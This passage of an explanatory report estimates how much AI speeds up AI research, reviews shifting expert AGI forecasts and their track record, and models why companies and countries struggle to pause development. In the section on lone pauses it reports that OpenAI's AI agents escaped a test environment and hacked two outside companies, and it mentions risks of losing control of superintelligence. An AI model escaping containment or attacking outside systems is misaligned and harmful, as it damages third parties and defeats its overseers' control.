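Anthropic's employees reported an even larger gain. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they chose emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the answer had reached 12. Cotra notes that this agrees well with her estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

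People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 experiment, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, and programmers have more practice with them, so the same error is unlikely today. But gains in speed can still overstate gains in value. When METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Some of the extra output was presumably work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

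Tadepalli argues that the large figures have absurd consequences. A labour uplift of 7 would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI. The table applies his argument to other levels of uplift. It uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and assumes that doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling their number. Together, these reproduce Tadepalli's figures.

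| Labour uplift | Researchers the company would sooner lose | Experimental compute it would sooner lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2.8 | 87% | 72% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% |

Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such trades. But these percentages depend on applying a simple formula far outside normal conditions, since no company has tried to do its research with 2% of its staff. They probably don't undermine Cotra's view either, given what she says about hiring.

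OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. He thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much.

This is the best evidence against a tenfold uplift, because people probably think harder about losing colleagues than about choosing an emoji. However, OpenAI's question compared two AI systems. The earlier one, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025 and was already useful for research, so the answers leave out what AI had contributed by then. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.6 times as productive, for example, the total uplift would be about 2.1. The survey also covered a different company, so it could be accurate even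 if Anthropic's researchers have gained more.

Anthropic's code offers a third way to estimate the uplift. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents, but called this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, worked out what it would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI did nothing for the other half, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of

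8^0.5 = 2.83

The estimated uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well coding can substitute for other work. It falls if AI mostly speeds up unimportant coding or uses more lines to do the same thing. If AI code were 1.8 times as long, for instance, the uplift could be about 2. Kwa's central estimate was roughly 2.5.

An uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast by Cotra's method, before any allowance for diminishing returns. That is within METR's range but well below its main estimate. Kwa's figure covers the spring, when code output per person was still rising quickly, and excludes any help with planning or interpreting experiments, so the uplift in October was probably higher. An uplift of 3 to 5 would be compatible with the code data and with AI speeding up overall progress by a factor somewhat below 1.7. An uplift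 of 10 requires either very rapid improvement over the summer or a great deal of help with work other than coding.

### How well AI chooses experiments

Whether AI helps with the rest of research depends largely on its research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. Its eight research problems include selecting training data and making a model resist attempts to misuse it. One AI model acted as the researcher and described each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, so a model that programmed well but had poor judgement would not score well as the researcher.

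Each researcher could use 40 hours of computation on one of Nvidia's H100 chips. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding model and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needed 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 counted as twice as efficient.

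Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. Efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since then.

This is stronger evidence than self-reports because it measures results. It also supports METR on timing, since the improvement sped up soon after Anthropic's overall progress did. But the quality of the models' final results, measured against the expert's final result, has not accelerated and has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can diverge because scores tend to rise quickly and then level off, so a slightly better researcher can match someone else's final score much sooner. A company that wants to save chips would care most about the efficiency measure, while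 one that needs a result nobody has achieved before would care more about final quality.

The problems were also easier to judge than most frontier research, because every researcher received a quick, reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models also did not have to choose which problem to work on.

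None of 540 final submissions by the models contained a component new to the research literature. Most combined or adjusted known methods. None of the human experts invented anything either, so 40 hours of computing may be too little to reveal inventiveness. Opus 5.5 would already be very useful to a company whose progress comes mainly from combining and tuning known methods.

### When a speed-up feeds on itself

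AI can double the pace of research without causing an intelligence explosion. The pace might rise once and stay there, or AI's help might produce better AI, which then helps more. People use "recursive self-improvement" for both cases, and also for research that needs no humans, so METR avoids it as a technical term in its July 2026 note on the subject. METR asks instead when an acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if an AI company got no more researchers or chips.

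Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper behind the note, give a condition for this:

r × e × k > 1

Here *r* is the proportional improvement in methods divided by the proportional increase in research effort that produces it. The variable *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *k* is the number of index points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of the methods' efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past data that *r* is about 1 and *k* is about 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if each extra index point increases research effort by at least 15%.

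Suppose researchers make their methods twice as efficient. With *k* at 6.5, the next model gains about 4.5 points. If each point is worth 15%, those points double the research effort, which eventually doubles the efficiency of methods again, and so on indefinitely. If each point is worth only 9%, the first doubling leads to a further improvement of about 1.5-fold, then 1.25-fold, then 1.13-fold. Efficiency ends up at about five times its starting level, and progress stops without more people or chips.

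Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true value has been about 9% per index point since early 2025. They took Anthropic employees' report of a fourfold productivity gain, which they consider too high, and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They made this calculation before METR's assessment, but using Cotra's larger figure would not change the answer. With Greenblatt's weights, a labour uplift of 10 increases total research effort about 3.6-fold. Even if that whole increase came from the same 16 points, each point would be worth about 8%.

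This is not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, 8% or 9% is an average, and recent points have probably added more than early ones. The condition requires research effort to double about every 4.5 points, and on TasteVal, efficiency with experimental compute has recently doubled every 4.6. That would be enough if every part of research were improving as fast as the choice of experiments, but there is no evidence that this is happening. Second, *r* is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that methods become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold figure, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, so even their 9% would satisfy the condition.

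Davidson used METR's assessment to update his view of each link in this chain. He now thinks that a rise in the index increases research labour much more than he had believed. He also thinks the assessment rules out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, under which extra labour would have achieved almost nothing without extra chips. This second inference holds only if labour was what sped up, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute will limit progress later, and he is unsure whether an explosion will happen.

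An acceleration could also begin and then fade. AI is better at some parts of research than others, and the parts it cannot improve gradually make up most of the remaining work. If two processes each use half of a company's training compute and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, total compute use only halves. Some improvements have a natural limit too. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that picks apples from the lower branches. The harvest rises sharply at first, but people still have to pick the higher apples until someone builds a taller robot.

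The acceleration might also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could speed up in the abilities useful for AI research but not in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. The loop would then lead to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) without quickly leading to TED-AI.

In its note, METR considers all of these limits and doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. Progress could also be very fast without a self-sustaining loop. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration goes no further, and companies are still adding chips.

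### What evidence would decide the matter

Much of the disagreement is about numbers that AI companies already have. The most useful would be how quickly Anthropic's experimental compute has grown since October 2025, which would show how much of the acceleration Tadepalli's explanation can account for. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how their research spending divides between staff, experiments, data and running AI models. Outsiders currently have only partial figures. For example, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%.

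Better measurements of labour uplift would take fewer resources. Anthropic could ask its own researchers OpenAI's question, with a world without AI as the comparison. Managers could estimate how much faster their teams would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would test the Cobb-Douglas assumption directly. The most convincing study would randomly assign teams different AI models or different amounts of compute and compare what they achieved. Companies might be reluctant to slow down some of their researchers for an experiment, but even a few weeks of results would be more informative than additional emoji polls.

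The rival explanations also imply different results for 2027. If large-scale reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration, the company's index scores should keep rising at about the present rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is the main cause and each generation helps more than the last, the scores should rise faster still. The recent rate is 29 points a year by dprkay's measurement, so an increase to 40 or 50 points a year in the first half of 2027 would be hard to explain without AI, unless training and experimental compute had also jumped.

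## How expert forecasts have moved, and how accurate they have been

Forecasters will probably change their dates again once those scores come in, as they have many times before. Since 2020, every major group that forecasts AGI has moved its date earlier, some by decades. Yet the chances of AGI by 2036 implied by their forecasts still range from below 10% to well above 50%. Much of that spread comes from who answered the question and how the organisers worded it.

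### AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the averaged curve reached 50% in 2047. The same method had given 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT was released.

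*Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, puts the researchers' estimate at a 25% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by the early 2030s. Together with their median date of 2047, that implies about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2036. For superintelligence, respondents' median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

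Other respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation, or the "full automation of labour". Their average forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, compared with a 50% chance by 2164 in the previous year's forecast. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job, yet the 50% dates for the two milestones are 69 years apart.

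Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The preceding questions also differed. Before estimating when all labour would be automated, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

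A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents, chosen at random, saw fixed probabilities and supplied the years ("when will the chance be 50%?"). The other half saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's in 2057, 34 years away. Because the groups were random, the wording almost certainly caused the gap. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

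The researchers' answers about nearer milestones moved much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average. That small change is hard to reconcile with a 13-year change in the HLMI date, which was probably more a general impression than a calculation.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. That is about seven years later than the 2023 median date for HLMI, a machine that is better than people at every task. Such a machine would be better at mathematics too, so the two answers contradict each other unless researchers had since pushed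 HLMI back by as much.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political and economic events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

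To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

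People often quote 2050 as the experts' median, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. To reach an overall 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which happens around 2057. The chance for 2036 follows from the same product:

P(AGI by end of 2036) = 0.8 × P(by end of 2036, if AGI comes before 2100)

If the first 25% is spread evenly between the survey and the end of 2039, about 19.5% falls before 2037, and the overall chance is 16%. If the curve starts more slowly, the result is nearer 13%. The typical expert on the panel therefore implied a chance of roughly one in seven. (This treats the medians of two separate questions as one person's forecast, so it is only approximate.)

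The definition explains some of the gap between this figure and the much higher ones from other groups. It excludes a TED-AI that a company keeps for its own research, because nobody could buy it, and one that costs ten times as much as a person. The survey also closed before the autumn's proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The panel has already become less sceptical. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so the rise cannot come from a change in membership. The rise was modest, and three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

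*Introducing LEAP*, the 2025 post that launched this panel, misreported the result of an earlier question. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the organisers had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario when 2030 came. A panellist could answer 23% whether certain of that share or very unsure of it. The organisers corrected the description after readers objected. In their 2026 question on AGI, they asked for a probability directly, which avoids this problem.

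### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Nearly 2,000 people have forecast when AGI will arrive on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them. In 2020 the median forecast was that AGI was about 50 years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, which implies a better than even chance by the end of 2036. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier.

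Metaculus's four-part definition includes skill at controlling a robot, which makes it stricter than a test of intellectual work. But it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The participants also seem unusually interested in AI, and may have joined because they already expected it to matter.

Superforecasters recruited for their general forecasting record have given much later dates. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the same definition as Metaculus. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of the difference, and the choice of forecasters probably explains much of the rest.

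| Group | Date of forecast | Milestone | Implied chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | About 33% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | Just under 10% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AGI, Metaculus definition | Below 25% |
| Longitudinal panel, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, panel definition | About 13% to 16% |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, Metaculus definition | Above 50% |

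### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past forecasts with the reasons for most of the changes, which surveys rarely do. Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030, and from late 2022 his median for AGI was 2027. Lifland's forecast moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. These dates don't all refer to the same milestone, so the early figures are rough.

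After *AI 2027* appeared, both men moved their forecasts later for about nine months and then earlier again. The table gives their medians for AGI, by which the AI Futures Project now means TED-AI. The 2025 and January 2026 dates come from the project's history of its forecasts. For April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives only the size of the shift, about a year and a half.

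| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected the group's model and took account of evidence that AI had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events were running behind the scenario, and a new model gave later dates |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The group published the new model |
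| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Time horizons grew faster than expected, and coding agents became much more useful |

The April change came partly from new measurements and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had thought an automated coder (AC) would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast for the AC's arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and then to November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and then to January 2030.

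By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved over 19 months from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back. New evidence justified at least part of each change, but a reader who followed every one would have made several large revisions and ended up close to where she started.

### Why forecasters move together

Metaculus's forecast dates moved later during 2025, and so did Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. People who read the same news should revise their forecasts in the same direction, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as is the agreement behind the November forecasts.

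The forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because an argument by Lifland and a colleague persuaded him. Lifland thinks he shortened his own forecast in 2024 partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI soon. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI's benefit to programmers was doubling every five months, although his own reading of the data suggested about three and a half months. Lifland and colleagues say Kokotajlo was partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland was also one of the leaders of Samotsvety, so forecasts from different organisations may share an author.

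A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the result is about 1.6. With 2,778 it is about 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but if it is anywhere near 0.6, a larger survey gives a more precise picture of what researchers think and hardly any more information about when AGI will arrive.

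Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power all show it. That is partly right, since a model based on computing power can go wrong for different reasons from a survey. But the methods are not fully independent, because the people who answer surveys read about the models, and the modellers adjust their assumptions when a new system impresses them.

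### How the predictions have turned out

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A September 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters in its earlier work had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of competition mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension. The institute's newer panel made the same mistake in late 2025, when its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so that score meant five correct answers.

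When the panel's spring 2026 survey opened, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. AI had almost reached the year-end forecast with more than seven months left.

A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months matches METR's original, slower trend. The faster trend since 2023 would have given more than six hours. In their longer-term forecast, the experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, although even the original trend would have reached it in autumn 2027. They were in effect predicting that progress would slow sharply after 2026. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which is closer to the trend.

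The largest errors were in mathematics. The panel's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI's system solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems. The experts had rightly considered this more likely than not, but it happened 14 years before the deadline. If the yearly chance had been constant, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year, so a result in 2026 was quite unlikely on their forecast. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

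Some errors have been in the other direction. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of these people had some experience of AI and expected HLMI within a few years.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, research engineering (a human expert's score is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
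| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group was much more accurate than the broader panel, but it too underestimated the industry's revenue, by almost half. In Todd's scorecard for the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated what happened by the most, and AI experts by somewhat less. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

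AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September it had graded five prominent predictions, and only one, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are too small and selective a sample to establish how reliable these forecasters are. The two assessments are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss. If Todd's rule held over longer periods, a two-year forecast would take between two and six years to come true. Anthropic's 2025 prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 would then come true between 2027 and 2031.

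### How closely events have followed AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, have used its numerical predictions to compare actual progress with the pace it forecast. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that progress had run at about 65% of that pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and by August Lifland and colleagues were giving a range of 70% to 90%.

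OpenAI's valuation and scores on software benchmarks were lower than the scenario predicted, while revenue was higher. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies into one national effort, but this had not happened.

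In the story, AI automates coding about 21 months after publication in April 2025 and becomes superintelligent after about 33 months. If real progress continues at a constant fraction of the story's pace, dividing those times by that fraction gives an estimate of how many months after publication each milestone will arrive.

| Pace relative to the story | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
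| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

In February Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the dates implied by a 65% pace were somewhat too early, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. The larger weakness of those dates is that the pace comes from predictions of benchmark scores and revenue for 2025 and 2026, which mostly extended existing trends. The claims for 2027 depend instead on AI speeding up its own development.

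Estimates of how much AI speeds up research have been erratic. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the speedup was much smaller than the story had predicted. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that it was five months ahead of the story's timeline. Real progress may explain part of the reversal, but such a large change in nine months means that forecasters cannot yet measure the speedup reliably.

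### Whether short-run accuracy helps with long-run dates

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because none of the forecast dates has arrived yet. Readers have to judge forecasters by their predictions about benchmarks and revenue, which may require different skills from predicting AGI.

Epoch AI's analysis found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Lifland and Ege Erdil have disagreed by many years about when AGI will arrive, but not much about benchmarks. Erdil puts less weight than Lifland on high scores as evidence that AI is close to doing real jobs.

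In terms of probability, a result should change someone's mind only if one side expected it more than the other did:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if AGI is near / chance of the result if AGI is far)

Suppose a reader puts the chance of TED-AI by 2036 at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If both sides of the debate expected the 2025 benchmark scores equally, she should stay at 40%. If she thinks the 2026 proofs were twice as likely if TED-AI is near as if it is not, her odds double to 4 to 3, or 57%. Someone who shares Erdil's view would raise the estimate less in response to the proofs, because mathematicians can check them.

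A forecaster can predict several trends correctly and still get the date wrong. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's retrospective on older models by Cotra and Davidson, which based their dates on computing power. Both models were close on company spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to about a fourfold gain, and 200% a year to about a 240-fold gain.

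Short-run errors still weaken a long-run forecast that relied on the mistaken predictions. The panel's experts expected time horizons to grow far more slowly than before, and any who chose 2050 for that reason should now choose an earlier date, though the errors do not show how much earlier. An expert who chose 2050 because she doubts that AI will learn law or medicine from so little data has less reason to change her forecast.

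The November forecasts can be checked much sooner. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and a sceptic gives 5%. A reader who trusts them equally today should put about 91% of her trust in the first forecaster if TED-AI arrives by then. If it doesn't, she should still put about 34% in him, because he also gave that outcome a 50% chance.

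## The case that nothing available would slow development

Nearly all of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Many people who build AI or make policy about it think that assumption is realistic. Some think only that no institution now has both the power and the means to slow frontier development. Others also think that nobody could create one in time.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic in June 2026 that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that the world has no mechanism for coordinating one. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, calls enforceable agreements between the United States and China "politically untenable" at present.

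In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He allowed that a slight slowdown was possible if democracies first gained a few years' lead by denying their rivals chips. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

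Amodei seems to have changed his view since January. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter in which employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. He would have little reason to ask for such a mechanism if he still thought nobody could build one.

### A company that stops alone

A company that stops improving its models while its rivals continue will lose customers, and then the revenue that pays for its chips and researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged that no company could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

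A company can pause development briefly without losing much. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked two outside companies, and it still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. A company would lose much more by pausing for a year. The table shows why, using invented payoffs for two companies, A and B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
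|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A continues | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B pauses AI development, company A gets a payoff of 5 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise. If an outside authority could fine a company more than 2 for continuing, each would do better by pausing, whatever the other did.

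### When the winner loses too

The first table leaves out the possibility that the race ends in disaster for everyone, including the winner. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Suppose that if either company continues, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that lowers each company's payoff by *L*. Every payoff in the table where at least one company continues then falls by *pL*, which is 4 if *p* is 10% and *L* is 40.

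| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −4, B gets 1 |
| A continues | A gets 1, B gets −4 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, since 3 is more than 1. Cheating no longer benefits a company once *pL* is greater than 2, the amount it used to gain by continuing alone. But if B continues, A still does better by continuing, because the danger exists anyway and A would also lose the market by pausing. Both companies want to pause together, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to.

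A needs less trust than one might think. It should pause if the probability that B pauses is more than

c / (c + g)

where *c* is what A loses by pausing when B continues, and *g* is what A gains by pausing when B pauses too. Here *c* is 1 and *g* is 2, so A needs to be only a little over 33% confident. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this argument about countries. In their example both sides get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. With those payoffs, 11% confidence is enough. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

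Adding more companies makes trust harder. Suppose there are eight developers, each with an independent 80% chance of pausing, and that one developer continuing would ruin the pause. For any one developer, the chance that the other seven all pause is only 21%, which is too low for the companies in the second table.

The second table also applies only to companies that believe in the danger. The first table still applies to a company that considers disaster very unlikely, so that company will continue whatever the others do, and the others will then continue too. A voluntary pause therefore needs broad agreement about the risk, which the heads of the leading companies do not have.

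### A country that stops alone

The same reasoning applies to countries, except that they risk military defeat rather than lost customers. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both as signs that Americans believe a race has begun. They think China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, and that American haste could provoke it to start. But individual Chinese companies are certainly trying to build it. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion.

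Even a government that takes the danger seriously may choose to race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building it, which it regards as just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, but would hold back if inspectors could reduce the 20% to 5%.

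At present, neither Washington nor Beijing could verify that the other was honouring a freeze on AI development. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without such verification, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Chatham House adds that China cannot accept outside access to its confidential models, and that the United States sees no reason to limit its own industry by treaty when it could do so by law.

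In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two countries that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. When they fear catastrophe more, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. If the loss they fear from catastrophe is large enough, both pause even without that trust. A country that is well ahead may pause while the one behind races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium today, but that rising concern about AI is creating more. In their model, countries are also more inclined to race when they are sure that superintelligence is possible, so confident forecasts could encourage a race.

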